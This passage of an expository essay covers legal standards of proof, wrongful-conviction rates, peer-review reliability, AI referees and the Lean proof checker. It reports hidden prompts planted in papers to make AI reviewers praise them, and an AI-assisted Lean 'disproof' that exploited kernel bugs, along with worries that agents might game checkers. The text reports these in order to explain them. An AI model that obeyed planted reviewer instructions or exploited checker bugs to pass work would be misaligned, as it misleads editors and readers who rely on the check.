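Cohen raised another problem with treating standards of proof as probabilities. Suppose the shop owner sues the firm that maintained his alarm, and the firm admits that it owed him a duty of care. He must still prove that it was careless and that its carelessness caused his loss. He shows that each is 70% likely, so he seems to win if the court checks each element separately against a 50% threshold. But if the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the firm is probably not liable. With three such elements, the probability would fall to 34%. As in the discursive dilemma, judging the parts gives a different answer from judging the whole, but here it can happen with a single judge.

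The elements of a real case are often related. If the alarm failed because of a fault that a careful engineer would have noticed, evidence of one element is also evidence of the other, and the probability of both could be as high as 70%. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The legal scholar Edward Cheng suggested comparing the owner's account with each rival account separately. The possibilities are:

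| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| The firm was careless, and this caused the loss | 0.49 |
| The first element is true and the second false | 0.21 |
| The second element is true and the first false | 0.21 |
| Both elements are false | 0.09 |

The owner's account is much more probable than each of the others. But the philosopher Rafal Urbaniak objects that Cheng has divided the defence case into three. The firm only has to say that at least one element is false, and the probability of that is 0.51.

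Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo avoid the arithmetic by comparing explanations, which they call relative plausibility. In a civil case, the side whose account better explains all the evidence should win. In a criminal case, the jury should convict only if there is a plausible account of guilt and no plausible account of innocence. Jurors compare whole stories, so they don't need to multiply the probabilities of separate elements. The approach also handles the rodeo case, because "he didn't pay" explains the attendance figures no better than "he paid". It describes jurors' thinking fairly well, but the better of two explanations may still be a bad one. If the owner's story is 40% likely, the firm's is 30% likely and there is a 30% chance that the truth is something neither side has thought of, the owner wins even though his story is probably false.

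### How often courts are wrong

Researchers usually have no better evidence of guilt than the jury had, so they can't measure a court's accuracy directly. Instead, they compare the jury's verdict with the judgment of someone else who heard the same trial.

In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel compared the jury's decision in 3,576 criminal trials with the verdict the judge said he would have given. Judge and jury agreed in 75% of the trials. In 17% the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted, and in 2% it convicted someone the judge would have acquitted. In the rest, the jury could not agree. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found about the same rate of agreement in a smaller study published in 2005.

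These figures set a minimum for the number of mistakes, even if nobody knows who was guilty. When the judge and jury disagree about whether to convict, one of them must be wrong about whether the defendant did it. They disagreed in 19% of trials, so the average error rate of judges and juries was at least 9.5%. Using a similar argument and more recent data, the statistician Bruce Spencer estimated in 2007 that juries were right in no more than 87% of the cases studied. Many of the mistakes are probably acquittals of guilty people, which the standard of proof is bound to produce. The rate of agreement sets no maximum, because the judge and jury can make the same mistake. If a convincing witness lies, for example, both will probably believe her.

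The best estimate of false convictions comes from American death sentences, because lawyers and judges search much harder for mistakes when someone may die. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, studied all 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 2004. Legal proceedings begun by the end of 2004 exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6%. That figure is probably too low, because many prisoners had reached death row only recently, and more than a third had moved from death row to ordinary prison, where they were only about an eighth as likely to be exonerated.

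Gross and colleagues therefore estimated how many prisoners would be exonerated if all stayed on death row. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a trial early. Suppose courts sentence 100 people to death and exonerate 2 in the first ten years. Then 50 of the others move to ordinary prison, and in the next ten years courts exonerate 1 of the 48 who remain. A simple count gives an exoneration rate of 3%. But the chance of getting through the first decade without exoneration was 98/100, and the chance of getting through the second was 47/48. Multiplying these gives 96%, so the estimated rate is 4%.

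The real figure was 4.1% after 21.4 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8% to 5.2%. Gross and colleagues regard it as a conservative estimate of the share who were innocent, because some innocent people are never exonerated and courts tend to move prisoners off death row when there are doubts about their guilt. Some exonerated people may have been guilty, but even if 10% of them were, the estimate would fall only to 3.7%.

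This is about 150 times the error rate that Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court gave in 2006. He arrived at 0.027% by dividing known exonerations by all felony convictions, which assumes that every innocent prisoner has already been exonerated. But the 4.1% doesn't apply to burglary or other crimes either. The police may pursue murders on weaker evidence because they are under pressure to solve them, and about 95% of American felony convictions come from negotiated guilty pleas, usually without a trial.

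By November 2025, the National Registry of Exonerations (2025), which American universities run, had recorded 3,750 exonerations since 1989. *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor* (Levy, 2026) quotes the Registry's latest annual report, which lists 97 exonerations in 2025. That is the lowest initial count for any year since 2013, but it will rise as the Registry learns of more cases. The count for 2024, for example, was 147 in the Registry's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) and has since risen to 158.

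Exoneration totals count the mistakes that someone has found and corrected, and a few discoveries can change them a great deal. Over four years, courts in Harris County, Texas, cleared nearly 140 people of possessing drugs. Officials there had found that many defendants pleaded guilty before laboratory tests showed they had not been carrying an illegal drug. A county that never tests the substance after a guilty plea would have no such exonerations.

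### Why mistakes last

A second trial offers little protection against a mistake in the evidence that nobody has noticed. Pennsylvania juries convicted Subramanyam Vedam of murdering a friend in 1983 and again in 1988. He was exonerated in October 2025, after more than 40 years in prison. His lawyers had found evidence that undermined a key witness and mistakes in the state expert's analysis of the bullet wounds.

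Courts treat verdicts as final even though, like the rulings of Hart's scorer, they can be wrong. Victims and defendants need to know when a case is over. A trial held 20 years later may also be less accurate than the first, because witnesses forget or die. The legal scholar Paul Bator argued in 1963 that a court which reopens a case can't be certain of the truth either, and that if the possibility of error were enough reason to reopen a case, no case would ever end. His argument is persuasive when the new court would hear much the same evidence, but much weaker when there is a new kind of evidence, such as DNA from a stain that nobody could test at the time of the first trial.

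American law nevertheless makes old convictions hard to reopen. In *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a federal court normally cannot overturn a state conviction because of new evidence of innocence unless the proceedings also violated the Constitution. Prisoners usually need a lawyer to get another hearing, and Gross and colleagues note that most convicted people never have one after the trial. Innocent people with short sentences may be released before anyone could finish investigating their cases.

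False acquittals are even less likely to come to light, since the police have little reason to keep investigating someone who can't be tried again. In 2003 England relaxed its rule against retrying acquitted people for the most serious crimes, if there is new and compelling evidence. Gary Dobson was acquitted of murdering the teenager Stephen Lawrence in 1996, but a jury convicted him in 2012 after scientists found a tiny bloodstain on his jacket.

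## What peer review certifies

Peer review, in which referees advise an editor on whether to publish a paper, certifies only that a few qualified people read the paper and that the editor then judged it good enough for the journal. Review comes early in the scrutiny of a paper. Science has no equivalent of the rule against double jeopardy, so other researchers can test the findings as often as they like, and a journal can withdraw the paper years after printing it.

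### From submission to publication

Suppose a psychologist runs an experiment that seems to show that people remember more of a list if they learn it standing up, and she submits a paper about it to a journal. An editor reads it quickly and may reject it at once, perhaps because it is obviously weak or belongs in a different journal. Otherwise the editor sends it to two or three referees who study memory. The referees usually know who she is but stay anonymous to her, though some journals hide the names on both sides. Each referee writes a report and recommends accepting the paper, rejecting it or asking for changes. The editor decides, and doesn't have to follow the majority. If the editor wants changes, the psychologist makes them or explains why she won't, and the referees may read the paper again.

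Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which referee thousands of papers at once. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reviewed 9,122 submissions in four months in 2021. It had more than 8,000 referees, and at least three reviewed almost every paper. Authors had a week to answer the reports, the referees discussed each paper, and 708 "area chairs" recommended decisions. The conference accepted about a quarter of the papers.

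Referees mostly judge what is written in the paper. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* describes their task as evaluating a paper's validity, quality and originality. The psychologist's referees would ask whether she decided at random who stood and who sat, whether her statistics support her conclusion, and whether somebody else had already done the experiment. They would normally trust that her 80 volunteers existed, that she copied their scores correctly, and that she hadn't run the experiment twice before without success. They have little time to do more. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* describes a trial at the *British Medical Journal* in which referees spent a little under two hours on each paper.

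A good deal can go wrong in the parts of a study that referees don't see. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports an attempt to recalculate the results of 64 articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. Independent teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles from the original researchers' final dataset, but only 28.4% from the raw data. The hard part was working out what the researchers had done in between, such as which participants they had left out and how they had constructed their variables. These findings show how much of the work a referee could not have checked from the article alone. They don't show that the other results were wrong, since nobody can rerun an analysis if some of the material is missing.

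Science did not have universal refereeing for most of its history. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, notes that *Nature* made outside refereeing mandatory only in 1973. In 1953, the journal published James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA without sending it to referees.

### Two committees, one paper

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees to find out how much of the outcome was luck. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated it on a larger scale in 2021.

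| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers on which they disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |

About half of the accepted papers would therefore have been different if other people had done the judging. The committees still agreed more often than they would have by chance. Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random, the 2021 committees' average, would disagree about 35% of all submissions (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). But the committees did little better than chance at choosing the very best work. In 2021 one committee picked 29 papers for special attention and the other picked 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

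The committees disagreed slightly more often than the judges and juries in Kalven and Zeisel's trials disagreed about whether to convict. But a defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and it is much less clear that there is a fact about whether a paper belongs in the best quarter of those submitted. Cortes and Lawrence treated each score as the sum of three parts: the quality that all referees see in the paper (variance 1.28), the referee's general harshness or generosity (0.24), and the referee's personal opinion of the paper (1.27). After the organisers corrected for harsh and generous referees, about half of the remaining variation in scores was personal opinion.

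Few of the disagreements in 2021 seem to have been about whether a paper was sound. The organisers accepted any paper that either committee wanted, unless it had a "fatal flaw". They rejected only four of the 203 disputed papers on this ground, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. So chance in refereeing mostly affects which papers appear in prestigious places. That is hard on researchers, but it matters less to an outsider who only wants to know whether a finding is true. A bigger concern for the outsider is flaws that both committees missed, which this kind of experiment cannot reveal.

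Cortes and Lawrence also counted the citations that the 2014 papers had received after seven years. The referees' scores had no significant correlation with citations among 414 accepted papers, but among 680 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher-scoring papers got more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that referees were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. Citations are a rough measure of a paper's worth, and a correlation is harder to find among accepted papers because their scores are all fairly high. But the conclusion fits how little the committees in 2021 agreed on their short lists of outstanding papers.

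More agreement would not necessarily be better. Two committees that always chose the papers with the longest reference lists would agree perfectly but choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence point out that some inconsistency can be useful if referees will make mistakes anyway. An author whose good paper is rejected by one committee can send it to another, but this won't help if every committee has the same prejudice.

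### Planted errors

A more direct way to test referees is to give them a paper with known mistakes. In a trial published in 1998, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking referees to sign their reports made a difference to this number.

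Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 referees at the *British Medical Journal*. They sent each referee three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. On average, referees found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. These figures may understate what referees noticed, because one who finds a fatal mistake may see no need to list the others. But referees who did not recommend rejection found even fewer errors, and fewer than 40% of them noticed the error that referees caught most often, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

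Several referees should catch more errors than one referee does. If a paper has nine errors and each referee has an independent 30% chance of noticing each one, three referees together will notice about six (1 − 0.7³, or 66%). But some errors are harder to notice than others. Suppose each referee has a 60% chance of noticing three of the errors and a 15% chance of noticing the other six. The average referee still finds 2.7 errors, but three referees together find only about five, because they tend to find the same easy ones. When only one referee objects to an error, the editor still has to recognise that this referee is right.

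Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers*, a review of ten randomised trials, found that training referees may have little or no effect on the quality of their reports. In the one trial that counted errors, trained referees found 3.25 out of nine on average, and untrained referees found 2.7. Emails reminding referees to consult a checklist also made little or no difference.

Reviewers may do better with a narrower task. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a study in which 119 junior researchers who had never refereed a trial used an online tool to check 119 reports of medical trials. They judged whether nine important points were properly reported, and were right about 6.39 of the nine on average. The journals' ordinary refereeing was right about 5.03, and random guessing would average 4.5. Ordinary referees were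 not specifically looking for these omissions, though a reader might well assume they were.

There is little evidence on whether refereeing makes papers better. A couple of older studies found that the editorial process made articles more readable and improved their reporting, though this may not hold at other journals. Hardly anyone has tested whether peer-reviewed findings are true more often than similar findings that were not reviewed. Such a test would be difficult because it requires first establishing which findings are true.

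### Acceptance by a journal and acceptance by a field

In 2010 the journal *Science* published a paper reporting that a bacterium from a Californian lake could use arsenic instead of phosphorus in its DNA. Other biologists objected within days, and in 2012 two groups reported that the bacterium needed phosphorus. *Science* did not retract the paper until July 2025, so it remained in the published record for about 13 years while few biologists accepted its main claim.

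Mathematicians can also accept a proof that no journal has reviewed. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal. Other mathematicians spent several years working through it and filling in details, and by 2006 they had accepted it.

A field accepts a finding gradually, as more researchers use it as a premise in their own work, rather than on the day a journal accepts the paper. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes a scientific record that would show separately that a claim has been published and how well it currently holds up. At present, readers often have to infer how well a claim holds up from the fact that it was published.

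Most of the checking that gives a finding its standing comes after publication. Some of it is criticism of the kind Longino's conditions are meant to protect, and some is deliberate replication, in which researchers repeat a study with new data. Much of it is a by-product of other work. For example, a chemist who uses a published reaction as one step in making a drug will soon find out if it doesn't work. Reuse is a good test of a finding only when the later work would fail if the finding were false, so citing a paper in an introduction doesn't test it.

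Retraction is the formal end of the process, in which a journal announces that readers should no longer rely on a paper but usually leaves it online with a notice attached. Unlike a ruling overturned on appeal, a retracted finding has often lost its standing long before the formal decision, as the one in the arsenic paper had. Retraction doesn't prove that a finding is false, since journals also retract papers for invented data or breaches of ethical rules. Publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, most of them from a single publisher, Hindawi, which had been investigating its own journals. Like the number of exonerations in Harris County, this total depends as much on how hard people looked as on how many mistakes there were.

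### How many findings survive

The largest recent test of published findings is SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers examined papers from the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports its attempts to repeat studies from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The teams obtained the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance. Most samples were large enough that the teams would almost certainly detect an effect as big as the original one.

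A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. An effect is usually called significant if data at least as striking would turn up less than 5% of the time when there was no real effect. By this standard, 49.3% of the papers replicated. The median correlation also fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so a typical cause went from explaining about 6% of the variation in its supposed effect to about 1%.

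Tyner and colleagues also tried twelve other definitions of success, and the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across all thirteen. The highest figure comes from pooling the original data with the new data, so it partly counts the original study as evidence for itself. The teams chose studies that they had the time and money to repeat, and nobody knows whether the rest would have done better or worse.

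These results are not very surprising given the best-known earlier project, which repeated 100 psychology studies and published its findings in 2015. Mo gives its success rate as 36% and The New York Times (2026) gives it as 39%. Both are right, because the first counts replications with statistically significant results and the second counts those that the project's researchers judged successful.

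SCORE also tested findings without collecting new data. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026), researchers who reran the original analysis on the original data got approximately the published result for 74% of 143 papers and exactly that result for 54%. Where the authors had shared their data and code, the figures rose to 91% and 77%. In a third study, at least five researchers analysed the data behind each of 100 papers however they thought best. About three-quarters of their analyses supported the original conclusion, but only a third gave results very close to the published ones. A referee who approves a reasonable analysis may not know that other reasonable analyses would have given different results.

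Many findings that fail to replicate may have come from papers with nothing wrong in them. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, and their experiments detect 80% of true effects and wrongly report 5% of false ones. They will get 80 correct positive results and 45 mistaken ones. If journals publish only positive results, 36% of the published findings will be false, even if every paper is honest and every method is sound. A referee who reads one of the 45 has no error to find. The referee also can't see the 875 unpublished negative results, which would show that most such ideas fail. Real journals come close to publishing only positive results. Tyner and colleagues collected every result from a sample of 200 papers and estimated that 89.6% were significant.

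### What a failed replication shows

In the example above, a published finding has a 64% chance of being true. If a fresh experiment of the same quality replicates it, the chance rises to about 97%, and if the experiment fails to, the chance falls to about 27%. A single failure is good evidence against a finding but doesn't refute it. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication often cannot settle whether a finding has replicated at typical sample sizes. Even with corrections for bias in the originals, pooling each of SCORE's pairs of studies gave evidence of some effect in 59% to 81% of cases, though the pooled effects were much closer in size to those in the replications than to those in the originals. Many of the disputed effects may be real but too small to matter.

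These calculations assume that everyone agrees the second study was a fair test. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that scientists disagree about exactly this. In *Changing Order* (1985), he discussed the physicist Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that he had used large aluminium bars to detect gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Other physicists built their own detectors and found nothing. Weber's supporters could say that those detectors didn't work. To know whether a detector worked, physicists had to know whether there were waves for it to detect, but they needed a working detector to find that out. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. He thought scientists get out of it by deciding whom to regard as competent, and that the experiments alone don't settle that decision.

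The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that Weber's critics had better arguments than that. They fed artificial pulses of known strength into their detectors and showed that the detectors could pick them up. They also found a mistake in one of Weber's computer programs. Because of a time-zone mix-up, Weber had also reported matching signals from two detectors in recordings made about four hours apart. Collins answered that artificial pulses are a fair test only if real waves would affect a detector in the same way. This is true, but physicists could examine that assumption separately, and the time-zone mistake counted against Weber whatever gravitational waves are like. The waves that physicists finally detected in 2015 were far too weak for Weber's bars to have picked up.

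The regress is harder to escape in fields that have nothing like an artificial pulse. Tyner and colleagues ask how to repeat now a 2009 study of American political behaviour that showed people pictures of President Obama. The new study could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the volunteers' own country. Calling any of these a replication means assuming that its differences from the original study don't matter, and the original authors can always object that they do.

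Researchers who blame a failed replication on unnoticed differences between the two studies will sometimes be right. But if such differences were the main reason for failed replications, we would expect replications to find larger effects about as often as smaller ones. In SCORE, the replication found a smaller effect for 80% of papers. It is plausible that some original researchers chose the conditions in which their effect was easiest to see, but that would make the effect less general than the paper probably led its readers to think. An author who makes this defence should be able to say which condition matters, so that somebody can test it.

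### AI authors and AI referees

AI has made it quicker to write papers and tempting not to read them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, a large AI conference, received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. It needed a committee of more than 28,000 people. The paper also cites a report in *Nature* that more than half of researchers now use AI when they referee, often against the rules.

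Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and classified 21% as written entirely by AI. It classified only 1% of the submitted papers that way, and 9% as more than half AI-written. Such software makes mistakes, and its results don't show whether a referee who used AI to write a report had read the paper.

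AAAI's organisers tried doing this openly. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The AI review did not include a score or replace a human referee. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, and OpenAI donated the computing.

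In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with the largest advantage in spotting technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor points and to contain technical errors of their own. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary, and authors were more enthusiastic than referees.

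Biswas and colleagues also tested their system on 783 flaws that an AI model had planted in published papers. The full system caught 64% of them, while a single request to the same kind of model caught 43%. The full system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). Its overall rate is hard to compare with the medical referees' 30% or so, because the papers and the errors were quite different and another AI model determined whether each review had caught the flaw.

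An earlier conference, Agents4Science, went further in October 2025 by using AI models as both lead authors and referees. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen et al., 2025) reports that three models, all since replaced by newer ones, scored all 253 complete submissions on a scale of 1 to 6. The average score was 2.3 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.2 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's review called one paper "technically flawless", but a human expert suspected that the paper reported only favourable results. More than half of the submissions had at least one reference that an automated search could not match to a real publication.

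AI referees also tend to make the same points as one another. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human referee, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. Two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human referees. Almost all of a second human referee's points are therefore new, although some may be the personal opinions that Cortes and Lawrence measured. A second AI reviewer adds less, for the same reason that a panel of nine models was worth about two independent votes.

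Authors can exploit the sameness of AI reviewers, because a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on every other copy. Flattering one human referee, by contrast, does not influence the next. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 papers online with instructions to AI reviewers, such as an order to give only positive comments, hidden from human readers in white or tiny text. Bianchi and colleagues found attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers in two papers and accepted neither paper.

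Mo argues that AI authors weaken peer review in a different way. Referees can take a scientist's data on trust partly because she could lose her career for making them up, and because they can question her. An AI agent has no career, and its answers may not reflect how it reached the result. The person who ran the agent could still lose their reputation, but may not know whether the result is right.

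In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe telling groups of AI agents to make useful progress in several fields without giving them any scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced more notes, drafts and proofs than the two researchers could review in months. The researchers had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. They write that journals assume an author has checked a paper before it reaches referees, but here nobody had done that first check. They could be more confident about some of the results without reading every line, because the agents had also proved those results in a proof assistant.

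## How a computer checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write mathematics in enough detail for a computer to check every step. The result of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone has read it, so researchers who can't keep up with their AI agents may still be confident in results the agents have proved this way.

Proofs in mathematics journals skip steps. An author writes "similarly" or "it is easy to see", and the referee either fills the gap or assumes that somebody could. A formal proof includes every step. It starts from axioms, statements that mathematicians accept without proof, and every later line follows from earlier ones by one of a short list of rules. Checking the steps takes no more insight than checking a long addition, but there are usually far too many for a person to check.

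### A small example

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement. The letters *p* and *q* stand for any two claims, such as "the alarm was off" and "the door was open", and *h* is the assumption that both are true. The conclusion, that *q* and *p* are both true, comes after the last colon in that line. The second line is the proof. It takes the right half of the assumption, then the left half, and joins them with `And.intro`, a rule that turns proofs of two claims into a proof of both.

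A part of Lean called the kernel decides whether to accept a proof. It works out what the second line proves and compares this with the first. The right half of *h* proves *q* and the left half proves *p*, so joining them in that order proves "*q* and *p*". This matches the conclusion, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the author had put the halves the other way round, the line would prove "*p* and *q*" and the kernel would reject it, even though any human reader would know what the author meant.

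A user can state a falsehood in Lean, such as "2 + 2 = 5", but a sound kernel would not accept any proof of it.

Longer proofs consist of steps like these, but authors seldom write out every step. They leave many to AI or to small programs called tactics, which search for the missing steps. Mistakes in a tactic do no harm, because the kernel still has to check everything it produces. For the same reason, the reader doesn't need to trust the author. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 and checking them without understanding any.

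### Assumptions and gaps

Mathematics in Lean normally uses three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat different objects as the same when a suitable relation connects them, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as one number. The third, the axiom of choice, lets them pick an object of some kind once they know one exists, even if they have no method for finding it. Together these axioms imply that every statement is either true or false, which intuitionistic logic does not assume. Most mathematicians readily accept all three.

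Lean lets authors add their own axioms, so anybody could declare the Riemann Hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Authors can also write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean will issue a warning and continue as if the proof were there. This helps people plan a long argument before filling in the details, but a finished proof must not depend on it. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one that `sorry` adds, so a reader can find such a gap without reading the proof.

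### Two ways to guard the gate

In the 1970s, the British computer scientist Robin Milner worked out how to stop the rest of a large program from interfering with its kernel. In his design, a theorem is a special kind of object that only the kernel can make, and only by applying a rule of inference. The rest of the program can call the kernel to apply a rule and can use the resulting theorem, much as shops can handle banknotes that only a central bank can issue. Once the program has the theorem, it can discard the steps of the proof.

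Lean stores the steps of each proof as an object that other programs can recheck, so someone who distrusts Lean's kernel can use a checker written by different people in a different programming language. However, stored proofs can be enormous, and a second checker helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

### A disproof that both checkers accepted

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, repeating this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every positive starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has found an exception.

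On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, written by Chris Bailey. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that can't be true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel could have accepted a "proof" of any statement, and the disproof gave no evidence about whether the conjecture is true.

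*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), published by Lean's creator on 1 August, explains that Lean's kernel had failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. The old version of nanoda did check that part, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof happened to exploit both. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen a public report of the nanoda bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report, and nanoda's bug had been corrected a week before that report.

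A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had copied the kernel's treatment of such definitions, so it added no protection against it.

Even checkers with unrelated bugs give less protection against a determined search than against honest mistakes. If two checkers each accept one flawed proof in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one flawed proof in a million. But a person or an AI system that wants to fool both can keep trying until something works. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), a Lean developer recalls that people began to worry about AI agents exploiting a bug instead of finding a proof. He had not yet seen an agent try this without being told to.

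### The spare car

Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist at Cambridge who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, thought the episode exposed a weakness in Lean's whole approach. He argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that Milner had made stored proofs unnecessary half a century earlier. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and noted that this time the second checker had failed too.

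Paulson also objected to how much Lean's kernel contains, because users have to trust every rule in a kernel. In set theory, or in the simple type theory that Isabelle mostly uses, mathematicians assume very little and derive the rest, including methods for defining complicated functions and data structures. If they make a mistake in deriving one of these methods, the kernel rejects the derivation. Lean's kernel has some of these methods built in, so a mistake there can let a contradiction through, as it did in July. Paulson acknowledged that Isabelle has had such bugs too, though he says far fewer than some other systems, and he recommended HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern was soundness.

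De Moura replied that independent checking still works, because it took two separate bugs to defeat it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, had also used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. Paulson had been unable to find examples like these, although they came from a deliberate search for bugs rather than from a theorem anyone had believed.

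A stored proof also lets the reader run the kernel separately, where the author's code can't reach it. This matters because a malicious author may tamper with the computer's memory or with Lean's compiled files, and a kernel running in the same program as the author's code may fail to detect this.

Paulson seems right that a kernel's size matters, though. Breitner thinks the theory behind the faulty feature was always plausible and the danger lay in its intricate bookkeeping. A smaller kernel avoids such bookkeeping, and Lean's developers have since started work on simpler kernels.

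### Checkers with proofs of their own

Tests can find bugs in a checker but can't show that none are left. To show that, somebody has to prove that the checker never accepts a proof of a false statement. Breitner first tried to avoid needing such a proof with a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. This would have justified each proof it accepted without showing that the checker itself was sound, but it was too slow to be practical.

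He then closely supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, and proved it consistent. "Consistent" here means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, a way of interpreting the accepted statements as truths about sets. No such model can make a contradiction true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of "False". It is also fast, checking all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds on eight processor threads. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced in October that con-leche came with Lean, along with nanoda, lean4lean and a second verified checker, con-ron.

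The guarantee still depends on several things:

- Set theory must be free of contradictions. Almost all mathematicians believe that it is, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.
- The official Lean kernel, which checked the consistency proof, must have been right about that proof.
- The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program must do so correctly, and the program and the computer must then run as they should.

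The official kernel only had to be right about this one proof, so relying on it here is less circular than it may seem, even though con-leche was meant to avoid trusting it. A bug elsewhere in the kernel wouldn't matter, and even a wrongly accepted consistency proof would do no harm if con-leche happened to be sound anyway.

Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, Rust, removes much of the risk from compiler bugs. Breitner used AI to write the translation and to prove that it follows the same checking method. A compiler bug could still make either program accept a bad proof, but the two compilers are unlikely to have the same bug. Running both programs protects well against such bugs, but not against a contradiction in set theory.

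### Certifying the Riemann Hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula predicts roughly how many there are below any given number. Below a million it predicts about 78,628, and the true figure is 78,498. The Riemann Hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000. Formally, the hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the primes. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that, under the hypothesis, all the function's zeros lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones.

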